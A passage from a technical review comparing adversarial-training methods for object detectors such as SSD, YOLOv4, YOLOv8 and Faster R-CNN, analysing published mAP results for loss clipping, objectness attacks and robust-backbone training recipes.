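DAG similarly drops a box as soon as the detector mislabels it. A ceiling is less exact, because a classification loss of 6 corresponds to a probability of 0.0025 for the correct class, so the attack continues on an object long after its label has changed. A ceiling of 2 corresponds to a probability of 0.14, which is closer to the point where the label changes. The same ceiling has a different meaning for the box loss, where a value of 6 could come from errors of 2 in all four offsets.

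Until one loss reaches its ceiling, clipping does nothing about conflict between the two tasks' gradients, because the attack adds them exactly as a plain total-loss attack does. Chen, Kung and Chen nevertheless write that clipping avoids interference between the tasks. The ceiling would hardly affect a one-step attack from a clean image, because most losses start well below it.

### Ceilings for tasks, boxes and classes

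The simplest version, task-oriented adversarial training (TOAT), puts one ceiling on the classification loss of the whole image and another on its box loss:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \min\{L_{cls}(x+\delta), \beta_{cls}\} + \min\{L_{box}(x+\delta), \beta_{box}\}.$$

This stops one task from dominating the attack, but one object can still dominate the others within a task. If the detector averages the classification loss over boxes, as SSD does, the average for the dog and the bicycle in the example reaches 6.1 only after the fourth step of the attack without a ceiling. The classification loss then drops out while the bicycle is still classified correctly, and the attack goes on to raise only the box-regression loss.

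Object-wise adversarial training (OWAT) clips each loss separately for each object:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \sum_i \Big( \min\{l_{cls,i}, \beta\} + \min\{l_{box,i}, \beta\} \Big).$$

The right-hand columns of the example follow this rule but leave out the box losses. "Object" here means a positive candidate box, and one real object can have many of them. In *Supplemental Materials for Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection* (2021), Chen, Kung and Chen say they attack every positive box before non-maximum suppression, along with a share of the background boxes. A dog with twenty positive boxes therefore still has twenty times as many terms in the sum as a dog with one.

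Class-wise adversarial training (CWAT) weights the clipped losses so that every class in the image counts equally. With $C$ classes present and $n_c$ positive boxes for class $c$, each box of class $c$ gets the weight $1/(C n_c)$. If nine boxes hold people and one holds a dog, each person box has a weight of 1/18 and the dog box 1/2. The class-wise attack was the strongest of the three that Chen, Kung and Chen compared on PASCAL VOC. It left their object-wise model with 20.3 mAP, compared with 22.5 for MTD's attack and 22.9 for the object-wise attack. They also write that training on the class-wise attack makes robustness more even across classes, but their VOC figures don't support this. Under that attack, the CWAT model's average precision ranges from 3.3 for cows to 43.5 for cars, a slightly wider spread than the object-wise model's 5.8 to 42.5. Li and colleagues later found no significant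 advantage for CWAT over plain total-loss training, although their formula for CWAT includes the class weights but leaves out the clipping.

The loss should be clipped only when generating the attack. If the clipped loss also trained the weights, the network would learn nothing from its worst errors, because their gradient would be zero. The paper's min-max formulas use the clipped loss for both, but its CWAT algorithm updates the weights with a different loss, apparently the ordinary one.

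### The ceiling experiment

Chen, Kung and Chen trained nine versions of the task-level method on PASCAL VOC with different ceilings. All use SSD and a training budget of 8. The scores below are mAP on clean images, under ten-step PGD on one loss, and under the class-wise attack, which raises both losses:

| Class ceiling | Box ceiling | Clean | Class attack | Box attack | Class-wise attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
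| None | None | 46.9 | 17.3 | 31.0 | 16.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 53.5 | 19.1 | 29.7 | 13.2 |
| 4 | 4 | 47.7 | 19.0 | 32.7 | 18.3 |
| 6 | 6 | 43.0 | 21.8 | 33.4 | 19.7 |
| 8 | 8 | 34.3 | 20.4 | 33.1 | 18.9 |
| 2 | 4 | 51.2 | 21.1 | 29.2 | 13.1 |
| 2 | 6 | 52.9 | 22.6 | 30.2 | 14.6 |
| 4 | 2 | 47.9 | 20.3 | 33.7 | 17.8 |
| 6 | 2 | 46.7 | 20.4 | 31.6 | 17.5 |

Every pair of ceilings improves the score under the class attack by 1.7 to 5.3 points, which is the paper's clearest support for clipping.

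The table supports only part of Chen, Kung and Chen's claim that ceilings of 2 protect better against box attacks and ceilings of 4 against class attacks. The claim about box attacks holds for one-step FGSM, where ceilings of 2 score 40.8 and ceilings of 4 score 39.6, but under ten-step attacks the model with ceilings of 4 is ahead by 3 points. The claim about class attacks holds in neither test. Ceilings of 2 score higher under the one-step attack, by 30.2 to 28.8, and the two models are nearly level under the ten-step attack.

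The figures better fit a pattern in which scores vary with the class ceiling but not consistently with the box ceiling. The three models with a class ceiling of 2 have the highest clean scores, between 51.2 and 53.5, and the lowest scores under the box attack, between 29.2 and 30.2. They also do worse under the class-wise attack than the model with no ceiling. The five models with higher class ceilings all score at least 31.6 under the box attack and at least 17.5 under the class-wise attack. The class ceiling's greater effect would make sense if the classification loss usually dominates the sum, as Dong and colleagues' measurements suggest, because the class ceiling would then determine how strong the training attack is.

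A low class ceiling surprisingly weakens protection against box attacks. Once the classification loss reaches its ceiling, the attack can raise only the box loss, so a low ceiling should produce more training against displaced boxes. Perhaps the training attack becomes too mild overall. The high clean scores suggest this, as does the earlier finding that Zhang and Wang's class-trained SSD resisted box attacks better than their box-trained one.

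With equal ceilings of 2, 4, 6 and 8, the clean score falls from 53.5 to 34.3, but with no ceiling it is 46.9. This is also puzzling, because a higher ceiling should come into play less often, so the results should approach those of the model with no ceiling. Either the losses often go far beyond 8 during training, or two runs of nearly the same training can end many points apart. The table has one run per setting, which isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

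The model with ceilings of 8 also scores higher on some attacked images than on clean ones, with 38.9 under the one-step box attack and 45.7 under Chen, Kung and Chen's version of DAG. Zhang and Wang's total-loss model did the same under RAP to a lesser degree, so here too the clean score may understate what the model has learned.

Chen, Kung and Chen chose ceilings of 6 for their other models. With these ceilings, the model scores 4.5 points higher under the class attack and 2.4 higher under the box attack than with no ceiling, but 3.9 lower on clean images. A class ceiling of 2 with a box ceiling of 6 would have scored 9.9 points higher on clean images and 0.8 higher under the class attack, but 3.2 lower under the box attack and 5.1 lower under the class-wise attack. The best pair depends on the attacks one expects. The scores come from the VOC test images, so if Chen, Kung and Chen used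 these scores to pick the ceilings, later scores on the same images will be slightly too high.

### Joint attacks compared with MTD

The main comparison sets the clipped methods, with ceilings of 6, against Chen, Kung and Chen's fast version of MTD:

| Training attack | VOC clean | VOC class attack | VOC box attack | COCO clean | COCO class attack | COCO box attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
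| None | 75.2 | 1.2 | 4.3 | 45.1 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| MTD, fast version | 46.6 | 22.1 | 35.1 | 24.2 | 13.0 | 13.4 |
| Task-level ceilings (TOAT) | 43.0 | 21.8 | 33.4 | 18.2 | 9.8 | 12.3 |
| Object-level ceilings (OWAT) | 51.8 | 22.9 | 37.2 | 21.1 | 10.0 | 14.0 |
| Object-level with class weights (CWAT) | 51.3 | 22.4 | 36.7 | 23.7 | 14.2 | 15.5 |

On VOC, the object-level model beats MTD by 0.8 points under the class attack and 2.1 under the box attack, which are small margins for single training runs. It leads by a more substantial 5.2 points on clean images. The task-level model scores lower than MTD in all three cases, so clipping whole tasks was not enough to make a joint attack the better choice.

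On MS-COCO, the object-level model falls 3 points behind MTD both on clean images and under the class attack, and leads by only 0.6 under the box attack. These results are weaker than expected, because MS-COCO's images are more crowded and should suit the method better, since one object has more neighbours to crowd out. Only the version with class weights beats MTD under both attacks, by 1.2 and 2.1 points, and it is 0.5 behind on clean images. Chen, Kung and Chen attribute its better results on MS-COCO to the larger number of classes per image, which gives the weights more to balance. That explanation is plausible, but it supports balancing classes and doesn't show whether a ceiling on each object helps in crowded scenes.

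The training procedure can matter as much as the loss. The fast scheme uses each batch four times in a row and updates both the perturbation and the weights on each pass, which avoids running a full PGD attack before every weight update. Chen, Kung and Chen also trained MTD without this shortcut on MS-COCO. The slower model scored 19.0 on clean images and 11.0 under the class attack, while the fast one scored 24.2 and 13.0. The training attack followed the same rule for both models, yet the 2.0-point gap under the class attack is more than twice the 0.8 points that separate the object-level model from MTD on VOC. It is unclear whether the object-level model used the fast scheme. The paper describes it as "PGD-based", but the supplement lists only two gradient computations per update for the proposed methods, which fits the fast scheme.

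One practical reason to use the joint attack is speed. MTD needs 23 gradient computations per weight update, according to the supplement, and Chen, Kung and Chen measured their fast CWAT as 3.19 times faster. But the figure of 23 assumes ten attack steps for each loss. Zhang and Wang's published algorithm takes one step for each, so the original MTD needs much less computation than this comparison implies.

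The class-trained and box-trained models that Chen, Kung and Chen reprint don't provide a controlled comparison of joint and single-loss attacks. These models have no entries for DAG or the class-wise attack, which also suggests that their results were copied from the 2019 work and don't come from new training runs. The starting points differed too. Zhang and Wang trained from scratch, while Chen, Kung and Chen fine-tuned an SSD that already scored 75.2. Taken at face value, the class-trained model has the highest score under the ten-step class attack, 0.7 points above the object-level model, but scores 3.8 points below it under the box attack.

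In Chen, Kung and Chen's tests, the object-level attack did slightly less damage than MTD's attack. It left an undefended SSD with 1.5 mAP, compared with 1.1 for MTD's attack. It left the object-level and class-weighted models with 22.9 and 22.4 mAP, again slightly more than MTD's attack did. The ten-step attack on the classification loss alone left those two models with exactly the same scores, so adding the clipped box loss made no visible difference to the damage. These results don't support the explanation that joint attacks make better training examples because they do more damage. The comparison omits the plain total-loss attack, so it doesn't show how much damage that attack loses by concentrating on objects the detector already gets wrong.

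## Training on attacks against the objectness score

Zhang and Wang, like Chen, Kung and Chen, train detectors on attacks that raise the classification and box-regression losses. YOLO detectors with an objectness score have a third loss, for that score. Choi and Tian argue that training attacks on these detectors should include the objectness loss, because the detectors are most vulnerable to attacks on it. They tested this on YOLOv4 with images of road traffic.

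### How objectness controls the other outputs

These detectors multiply a box's objectness by its class probability, so an attack can hide a car or create a false object by changing objectness, without changing the class or box predictions. To hide a car, the attack lowers the objectness of the car's box. A candidate box on empty road also has a position and class probabilities, but the detector normally doesn't report it because its objectness is close to zero. If an attack raises that objectness to 0.9 and the box's highest class probability is 0.6, the detector reports a false object with a score of 0.54.

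The objectness loss penalises low objectness on real objects and high objectness on empty boxes, so an attack that raises it pushes towards both errors. Most of the push should be on the empty boxes because there are so many of them. The size of the loss's slope with respect to a box's raw objectness output is the objectness for an empty box, and one minus the objectness for a box on an object. Suppose an image has 10,000 empty boxes with an objectness of 0.01 and ten car boxes with an objectness of 0.9. The slopes add up to 100 for the empty boxes and 1 for the car boxes. YOLOv4 can give empty boxes a lower weight, but even with a weight of 0.5 their total would be 50. This is only a rough guide, because the boxes' gradients partly cancel when they reach the pixels.

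Choi and Tian's example images fit this estimate. YOLOv4 reported many false objects under the objectness attack and far fewer under the class and box attacks.

### Choosing among three attacked images

Choi and Tian extend MTD's selection rule from two candidates to three. For each training image they make a class-attacked, a box-attacked and an objectness-attacked version, using FGSM with a budget of 4. They keep the version with the highest total loss and train on it together with the clean image:

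$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[L(\theta, x, y) + \max_{x' \in \{A_{cls}(x),\, A_{box}(x),\, A_{obj}(x)\}} L(\theta, x', y)\Big].$$

MTD lacks the first term because it never trains on clean images. Det-AdvProp includes that term but also uses separate normalisation layers, which Choi and Tian's algorithm doesn't have.

Choi and Tian base their argument for adding the third candidate on a t-SNE map of one KITTI image. The objectness-attacked versions of the image partly overlapped both the class-attacked and the box-attacked versions, which didn't overlap each other. From this, Choi and Tian conclude that the objectness gradients lie between the other two. An attack on classes or boxes would then probably neglect the other task, while an attack on objectness would be more likely to harm all three.

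The t-SNE map is weak evidence for this claim, because t-SNE mainly preserves which points are close neighbours, and the position of one cluster between two others may mean little. Measuring how much an objectness attack raises the class and box losses would have been a more direct test, but Choi and Tian don't report those figures. The claim also isn't needed to explain why the attack works. The detector multiplies objectness by class probability, so an objectness attack could hide every car even if its gradient had nothing in common with the class and box gradients.

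### Attacks on an undefended YOLOv4

The experiments use two datasets. KITTI has 7,481 labelled driving images, half of which Choi and Tian used for training, and three classes: car, cyclist and pedestrian. COCO_traffic is a part of MS-COCO with eight classes related to traffic and 71,536 training images. YOLOv4 scored 80.10 mAP on clean KITTI images and 66.10 on clean COCO_traffic images. With a budget of 8, it lost the following number of points under one-step FGSM and ten-step PGD:

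| Loss attacked | KITTI, FGSM | KITTI, PGD | COCO_traffic, FGSM | COCO_traffic, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class | 9.65 | 9.59 | 3.22 | 3.58 |
| Box | 10.44 | 10.66 | 3.30 | 3.24 |
| Objectness | 27.31 | 55.83 | 12.45 | 47.08 |
| Total | 22.04 | 55.48 | 12.33 | 46.88 |

With PGD, the objectness attack does more than five times as much damage as the class or box attack on KITTI, and about thirteen times as much on COCO_traffic. Even with a small budget of 2, the detector loses 42.64 points on KITTI under the objectness attack.

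Taking ten steps instead of one roughly doubles the damage from the objectness attack on KITTI and nearly quadruples it on COCO_traffic, but makes almost no difference to the class and box attacks. Choi and Tian don't report the losses the attacks reached, so the extra steps may have either failed to raise the class and box losses or raised them without causing more errors.

Under PGD, the total-loss attack comes within half a point of the objectness attack, so on YOLOv4 it is probably mostly an objectness attack. This may be because the objectness loss has much larger slopes. In the earlier example, only the ten car boxes enter the class loss, and with a car probability of 0.95 each, their slopes for the correct class add up to 0.5, compared with about 100 for objectness. Under FGSM on KITTI, however, the total-loss attack is 5.27 points weaker than the objectness attack, so adding the other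 two losses does weaken a one-step attack.

### Training results

Choi and Tian trained YOLOv4 with six different training attacks and tested each model under ten-step PGD with a budget of 4. The scores are in mAP:

| Training attack | KITTI, objectness attack | KITTI, total-loss attack | COCO_traffic, objectness attack | COCO_traffic, total-loss attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.43 | 28.63 | 22.17 | 22.29 |
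| Class | 39.29 | 39.70 | 31.71 | 31.58 |
| Box | 37.86 | 37.61 | 33.23 | 32.10 |
| MTD | 36.13 | 35.94 | 33.26 | 33.20 |
| Total loss | 39.65 | 40.65 | 34.58 | 33.44 |
| Objectness | 49.43 | 48.83 | 33.30 | 32.69 |
| Strongest of three | 42.26 | 41.86 | 34.77 | 33.61 |

On KITTI, training on objectness attacks alone works best. Under the objectness attack, the resulting model scores 7.17 points higher than the three-way method, 9.78 higher than total-loss training and 13.30 higher than MTD. On COCO_traffic, it ranks third among the six trained models, whose scores range from 31.71 to 34.77.

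Choi and Tian suggest that the class and box gradients conflict more on KITTI, so training there works better when it ignores both and focuses on objectness. They show a gradient map only for a KITTI image, so the comparison with COCO_traffic is a guess. The strength of the one-step training attacks may also have contributed. At the training budget of 4, the FGSM objectness attack lowered the undefended KITTI model's score by 16.85 points and the total-loss attack lowered it by 13.88, while on COCO_traffic the drops were almost the same, 9.74 and 9.40. Chance may also have affected the KITTI results more, because the models there were trained on only about 3,700 images and the table has only one score per model.

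Under the objectness attack, total-loss training beat MTD by 3.52 points on KITTI and 1.32 on COCO_traffic. This reverses Zhang and Wang's result for SSD, but it doesn't show that mixing gradients is harmless. MTD chooses between a class attack and a box attack, and on YOLOv4 only the total-loss attack includes the objectness loss. MTD was therefore at a disadvantage in a test that attacked mainly objectness, whether or not its selection rule is sound.

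The three-way method gives a fairer comparison because it uses the same three losses as the total-loss attack but never adds their gradients. Under the objectness attack, it scores 2.61 points higher than total-loss training on KITTI and 0.19 points higher on COCO_traffic. This gives the selection rule some support on KITTI and almost none on COCO_traffic. Even the KITTI lead may come partly from the clean images in the three-way method's training loss, since Choi and Tian don't specify whether the total-loss model also trained on clean images.

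It is odd that the three-way model falls so far behind the objectness-trained one on KITTI. If the objectness attack usually produces the highest total loss, the rule should select it most of the time, and the two models should be similar. Choi and Tian don't report how often the rule selected each attack, or how the trained models scored on clean images and under class or box attacks. So the 49.43 could come with a large loss of accuracy on clean images, or with little protection against wrong labels.

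### One name for different class attacks

A class attack with a budget of 8 reduced Zhang and Wang's SSD from 72.1 to 1.5 mAP, whereas the ten-step class attack reduced YOLOv4 only from 80.10 to 70.51. The loss formulas may explain this difference, but no published experiment has tested this explanation directly.

Background is one of SSD's classes, so an attack on its classification loss can make it miss a dog or mislabel it. The attack can also create false objects. SSD's loss includes up to three background boxes for every positive one, so a box on empty grass can be among them. Raising that box's loss lowers its background probability, which raises the total probability of the object classes.

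In YOLOv4, the class loss covers only boxes assigned to a real object, so a box containing only grass contributes nothing to an attack on that loss. The class loss also excludes objectness, so the attack mainly affects which class the detector assigns to objects it still finds.

| Error | Class attack on SSD | Class attack on YOLOv4 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | Directly | Directly |
| Missed object | Directly, through the background class | Only if every class probability falls, or through the backbone |
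| False object | Directly, through the background class | Only through the backbone |

"Class attack" therefore means different things for different detectors. The nearest YOLOv4 equivalent of a class attack on SSD would be an attack on the class and objectness losses together. An SSD trained on class attacks is also trained to separate objects from background, while a YOLOv4 trained on them is trained mainly to tell cars from cyclists and pedestrians.

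Experiments with patches support this reading. In *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores*, Na, Lee and colleagues (2025) made printable patches that hide snacks and fruit from automated checkout systems. They compared patches trained to lower only the objectness score, only the class score, or the product of the two. The product worked best in every case. Between the single scores, objectness worked better against YOLOv5 and the class score worked better against Faster R-CNN, whose second stage has a background class. Na and colleagues attribute this difference to the order in which each detector makes its decisions. YOLOv5 uses objectness to decide whether an object is present, so lowering the class score may not hide an object it recognises strongly. In Faster R-CNN, the second stage can still identify an object after an attack has lowered the first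 stage's object score.

They also tested three attack goals on YOLOv5 in a mock shop. Patches that hid an item worked in 69.1% of video frames for snacks and 77.6% for fruit. Patches that only changed an item's label used the class scores alone and worked in about 10% of frames. Changing the label was harder, however, because the patch had to produce one particular wrong class.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found similar evidence for small perturbations in *Can't Slow Me Down*, a study of latency attacks. These attacks slow a detector down by flooding it with false objects. Non-maximum suppression compares boxes in pairs, so beyond a certain point its running time grows with the square of the number of boxes. They compared a detector's output under a latency attack with its output under attacks on single training losses. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for outputs that point in the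 same direction, was between 0.875 and 0.95 for the objectness attack and between 0 and 0.2 for the class attack. We would expect this if a class attack on a detector with an objectness score creates few false objects.

Two results show that where a detector makes the background decision can't be the whole explanation. The box loss covers only boxes on objects in both SSD and YOLOv4, yet a box attack reduced the mAP of Zhang and Wang's SSD to 0.0 and lowered YOLOv4's by only 10.66 points. YOLOv4 or its driving data must therefore have some other advantage, such as a stronger backbone or a different form of box loss. Changing labels alone can also ruin a YOLO detector's mAP. Chow and colleagues' mislabeling attacks reduced YOLOv3 to less than 5 mAP on PASCAL VOC, with about the same budget and number of steps as Choi and Tian's class attack.

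Targeting a specific wrong label may have helped the mislabeling attacks. If a dog box has a cat probability of 0.10 and the target is "cat", the slope for the cat output is 0.90, which is large even though the dog still has the right label. An untargeted class attack on a dog probability of 0.95 has a slope of only 0.05 for the dog output, and its slope is larger for objects that the detector already gets wrong. SSD's class attack has the same weakness on real objects, but it can also do damage through the background boxes. A direct test would be to leave the background boxes out of SSD's class attack, which should make it much weaker if the inference is right.

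### Tests on newer YOLO versions

Wang and colleagues also retested MTD and Choi and Tian's defence on small versions of YOLOv3, YOLOv5 and YOLOv8. They started from pretrained models and trained with four-step PGD and a budget of 1. They describe Choi and Tian's defence as attacking the objectness loss and otherwise training as MTD does, so it is unclear whether Wang and colleagues used the three-way rule. Their own method also attacks objectness, but masks most of each object so that the perturbation falls mainly on the background. They chose this because their latency attacks created false objects more easily on the background than on real objects.

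The three test attacks, Daedalus, Phantom Sponge and Overload, all create false objects. These are the mAP scores on PASCAL VOC for two of the detectors:

| Detector and training | Clean | Daedalus | Phantom Sponge | Overload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5s, ordinary | 73.3 | 12.8 | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| YOLOv5s, MTD | 57.7 | 50.1 | 54.7 | 49.4 |
| YOLOv5s, Choi and Tian | 55.9 | 48.4 | 53.3 | 49.2 |
| YOLOv5s, objectness with mask | 68.9 | 50.3 | 61.3 | 53.3 |
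| YOLOv8s, ordinary | 82.5 | 18.8 | 6.8 | 7.7 |
| YOLOv8s, MTD | 68.8 | 65.1 | 61.3 | 53.0 |
| YOLOv8s, Choi and Tian | 68.7 | 64.3 | 64.6 | 62.4 |
| YOLOv8s, objectness with mask | 72.6 | 69.7 | 66.1 | 66.5 |

Across three detectors, three datasets and three attacks, MTD scored higher than Choi and Tian's objectness-based defence in 18 of 27 comparisons, even though attacks that create false objects should favour a defence of that kind. Most of the differences were below 2 points. The one large lead for objectness training was 9.4 points, for YOLOv8s on VOC under Overload. On BDD, a driving dataset and so the closest of the three to KITTI, objectness training beat MTD by 1.5 to 4.3 points on the small YOLOv3, but MTD was slightly ahead in most of the tests on YOLOv5s and YOLOv8s. None of these comparisons reproduced Choi and Tian's 13-point lead on KITTI.

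MTD's advantage on YOLOv5s seems to come mostly from better accuracy on clean images. An earlier version of the work, *Underload* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), includes VOC results for weaker attacks. MTD led by about 2 points under attacks too weak to do much harm even to an undefended detector, close to its 1.8-point lead on clean images. Under the strongest attacks, the lead shrank to between 0.3 and 1.7 points. Objectness training may therefore protect slightly better against false objects but reduce accuracy on clean images enough to cancel the benefit.

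The mask made a larger difference than the choice of loss. On YOLOv5s under Phantom Sponge, the masked method beat Choi and Tian's defence by 8.0 points, while MTD beat it by 1.4. The masked method also kept 13 points more on clean images, and it came first in all 27 comparisons. Both of the objectness methods attack the same loss, so the gap must come from where the perturbation falls or from other details of the training. (Wang and colleagues' method also adjusts the size of the mask until the number of boxes suits the hardware.)

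YOLOv8 has no objectness output, and Wang and colleagues describe its objectness as embedded in the classification. *Efficient Brood Cell Detection in Layer Trap Nests for Bees and Wasps* (2026) describes a YOLO loss of this kind, with only a class part and a box part. Only boxes that contain objects count towards the box part, but every prediction from every grid cell counts towards the class part. If the detector finds a brood cell that the training labels omit, the detection counts as a false positive and raises the class loss.

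A class attack on such a detector should therefore behave more like one on SSD than one on YOLOv4. The detector has no background class, but every empty box counts towards the loss for each class, so raising an empty box's probability for "car" raises the loss and can produce a false car. Lowering every class probability on a real car hides it. MTD's class attack would then include an objectness attack on YOLOv8, which MTD lacks on YOLOv4. The YOLOv8 scores above are a poor test of this, since Wang and colleagues don't say which loss replaced objectness in Choi and Tian's defence. If they used the class loss, the objectness-trained YOLOv8 was in effect trained on class attacks.

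Other recent tests show that detectors without an objectness output are easy to attack, but these tests don't separate the losses. *AdvYOLO* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attacked YOLOv5su (a version of YOLOv5 with a newer output head), YOLOv8s, YOLOv9s and YOLOv11s on aerial and satellite images. With a budget of 20 and 25 steps, the attacks removed nearly 99% of a model's mAP when they used that model's own gradients, and less than 25% when they used another model's. Pham and colleagues perturbed the confidence scores of several detectors, including YOLOv8, and report success rates of up to 100% with access to the attacked model and up to 98% without it.

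*Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) describes repeated rounds of attack and retraining on YOLOv10. In each round, researchers trained patches against the latest version of the detector, then retrained the detector on those patches. They found that adversarial training alone was not enough to protect it, and that patches from later rounds worked better against other detectors than patches from earlier ones.

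## The view that the choice of loss matters little

Each comparison so far used its own detector, training schedule and test attack, so the rankings are hard to combine. Li and colleagues (2023, revised 2025) trained detectors with MTD, CWAT and plain total-loss attacks under the same conditions and gave them the same test. The three methods performed almost equally well. Starting with a backbone already adversarially trained as an image classifier produced a much larger gain.

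### Three training attacks under one test

The retest uses SSD and Faster R-CNN on PASCAL VOC, with a budget of 8. Li and colleagues first trained each detector on clean VOC images and then continued with one of the three kinds of adversarial training. The test attacks take 20 PGD steps of size 2, the most damaging of four step sizes they tried. One attack raises the classification loss, one the box loss, and the class-wise attack raises both. The scores are in mAP. Where a cell has two, the first is for an ordinary backbone and the second for one that was already robust:

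| Detector and training attack | Clean | Class attack | Box attack | Class-wise attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD, none | 76.2 | 1.3 | 5.3 | 1.4 |
| SSD, MTD | 55.3 / 58.3 | 19.6 / 25.1 | 38.1 / 44.5 | 19.6 / 25.1 |
| SSD, CWAT | 54.2 / 57.4 | 21.0 / 27.7 | 38.5 / 44.9 | 20.4 / 26.1 |
| SSD, total loss | 54.8 / 58.2 | 20.7 / 25.2 | 37.7 / 44.8 | 20.3 / 24.7 |
| Faster R-CNN, none | 80.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
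| Faster R-CNN, MTD | 60.0 / 70.0 | 18.2 / 30.8 | 39.7 / 51.4 | 20.7 / 33.2 |
| Faster R-CNN, CWAT | 58.2 / 69.0 | 19.1 / 32.2 | 39.8 / 51.7 | 20.8 / 33.7 |
| Faster R-CNN, total loss | 58.5 / 69.7 | 19.0 / 32.2 | 40.3 / 51.8 | 21.8 / 34.4 |

With ordinary backbones, the three methods are never more than 1.4 points apart under any attack. Zhang and Wang had MTD 10.8 points ahead of total-loss training under a class attack on SSD, and here it is 1.1 points behind. MTD does keep the highest clean score on both detectors, by 0.5 and 1.5 points. The table has one score per model, and differences this small could easily come from chance. (RobustDet, the defence that Dong and colleagues proposed, did worse in this test than an undefended SSD.)

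Li and colleagues retrained the MTD and CWAT detectors, so the table tests the methods, not the original models. The starting point of training may explain part of the change. Zhang and Wang trained from scratch, and their total-loss attack may have been too strong for a network that could not yet detect anything. A detector that already works on clean images should be less disrupted by such an attack. But Chen, Kung and Chen also started from a trained SSD, and in their experiments MTD still beat uncapped joint training by 4.8 points under a class attack, so the starting point can't explain the whole change.

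### A backbone that has already seen attacks

Developers rarely train a detector's backbone from scratch. They usually take a network trained to classify images from ImageNet, a dataset of more than a million labelled photographs, add detection layers and train the whole network on a smaller detection dataset. According to Li and colleagues, earlier work on robust detectors used backbones trained only on clean images in the ImageNet stage. They expect this to give poor results because such a backbone is itself easy to fool, and because adversarial training needs far more data than ordinary training, while detection datasets are usually small.

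Their recipe does part of the adversarial training on ImageNet. The detector starts with a publicly released ResNet-50 backbone that had learned to classify attacked ImageNet photographs. The whole detector then trains on attacked detection images with the AdamW optimiser. The backbone's learning rate, which controls how far each update moves its weights, is a tenth of the rate for the other layers. This is meant to preserve the backbone's robustness while the new detection layers learn at normal speed.

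To save time, the recipe recycles gradients, much like the fast scheme that Chen, Kung and Chen used. On each of four passes over a batch, a single backward computation gives the gradients for both the weights and the pixels. The pixel gradient updates the perturbation for the next pass:

$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}\big(\delta + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\delta, y)),\; -\epsilon,\; \epsilon\big).$$

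Here $L$ is the loss that the chosen method attacks. This scheme needs one backward pass per weight update, compared with about eleven for training with a ten-step PGD attack. Li and colleagues also train for a quarter as many epochs, so the total computation is close to that of ordinary training.

The perturbation starts at zero and moves by the full budget each time, so at a budget of 8 every pixel value changes by −8, 0 or 8. In the published algorithm, the perturbation also carries over from one batch to the next, so the first pass over a new batch uses a pattern made for other images, which is probably a weak attack. This could explain why the number of passes matters. With two passes per batch, Faster R-CNN scored 75.7 on clean images but only 25.7 under the class attack. Four passes gave 69.7 and 32.2, and six gave 64.7 and 31.1. A full ten-step PGD attack, which takes roughly ten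 times the computation, gave 68.9 and 32.4, almost the same as four passes.

The recipe raised the mAP of Faster R-CNN trained on total-loss attacks from 19.0 to 32.2 under the class attack and from 40.3 to 51.8 under the box attack. Its mAP on clean images also rose, from 58.5 to 69.7, which is unusual because most changes that make a detector more robust reduce its accuracy on clean images. SSD gained less, between 4.5 and 6.7 points under the class attack. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to Faster R-CNN's larger input images.

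### Which part of the recipe does the work

The recipe changes the backbone, the optimiser and the learning rate at once. Li and colleagues separated the effects of these changes in a series of runs with Faster R-CNN and total-loss attacks. In the table below, SGD is the older optimiser that the detectors in the retest were trained with.

| Backbone at the start | Optimiser | Backbone learning rate | Clean | Class attack | Box attack |
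|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on clean ImageNet | SGD | Full | 44.6 | 15.7 | 34.6 |
| From a detector trained on clean VOC | SGD | Full | 58.5 | 19.0 | 40.3 |
| From a detector trained on clean VOC | AdamW | Full | 54.2 | 20.0 | 39.1 |
| Trained on attacked ImageNet | SGD | Full | 64.7 | 29.0 | 49.0 |
| Trained on attacked ImageNet | SGD | One tenth | 67.9 | 31.1 | 51.5 |
| Trained on attacked ImageNet | AdamW | One tenth | 69.7 | 32.2 | 51.8 |
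| Trained on attacked ImageNet | AdamW | Full | 54.2 | 21.2 | 40.4 |
| Trained on attacked ImageNet | AdamW | Zero | 64.5 | 30.0 | 49.9 |

Of the 13.2 points gained under the class attack, the backbone accounts for 10.0, the lower learning rate for 2.1 and AdamW for 1.1. These shares depend on the order in which the changes are made. With AdamW at the full learning rate, the robust backbone adds only 1.2 points, presumably because large updates overwrite what it learned on ImageNet. Raising the learning rate from a tenth of the full rate to a fifth lowers the score by 3.7 points, to 28.5. That is more than the largest gap between MTD, CWAT and total-loss training anywhere in the retest, which is 2.6 points. A developer who compared two training attacks with slightly different optimiser settings could easily mistake the effect of the settings for an effect of the attacks.

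The run with a backbone learning rate of zero is the most informative about the choice of loss. Its backbone stays fixed after adversarial training on ImageNet, where attacks targeted only the classification of whole images, so it never trained on bounding boxes. Yet the detector built on it scores 49.9 under the box attack, 9.6 points more than the conventionally trained detector, whose backbone trained on attacks on the box loss. Zhang and Wang similarly found that their class-trained SSD resisted box attacks better than their box-trained one. The run doesn't show that developers can ignore the box loss, because the layers after the backbone still trained on total-loss attacks.

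Extra training time does not explain the gain. Adversarial training on ImageNet usually takes three or four times as long as ordinary training, so Li and colleagues tried training the detector for longer instead. When they gave a detector with an ordinary backbone ten times as much adversarial training on VOC, its robustness improved slightly and then levelled off far below the recipe's result. Doubling the recipe's training time raised the score on clean images by 0.4 points and lowered it by about a point under each attack.

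### Three other comparisons on MS-COCO

On MS-COCO, Li and colleagues applied the recipe to three detectors that work in different ways. Faster R-CNN has two stages, FCOS predicts boxes directly from points on a grid without any preset boxes, and DN-DETR is a transformer. All three trained on total-loss attacks with a budget of 4, and all used a ResNet-50 backbone. In each cell, the score with an ordinary backbone comes first and the score with the recipe second:

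| Detector | Clean | Class attack | Box attack | Class-wise attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 41.2 / 49.3 | 18.6 / 25.5 | 33.7 / 40.5 | 22.1 / 29.3 |
| FCOS | 35.6 / 46.6 | 17.7 / 25.2 | 33.9 / 44.4 | 16.6 / 24.0 |
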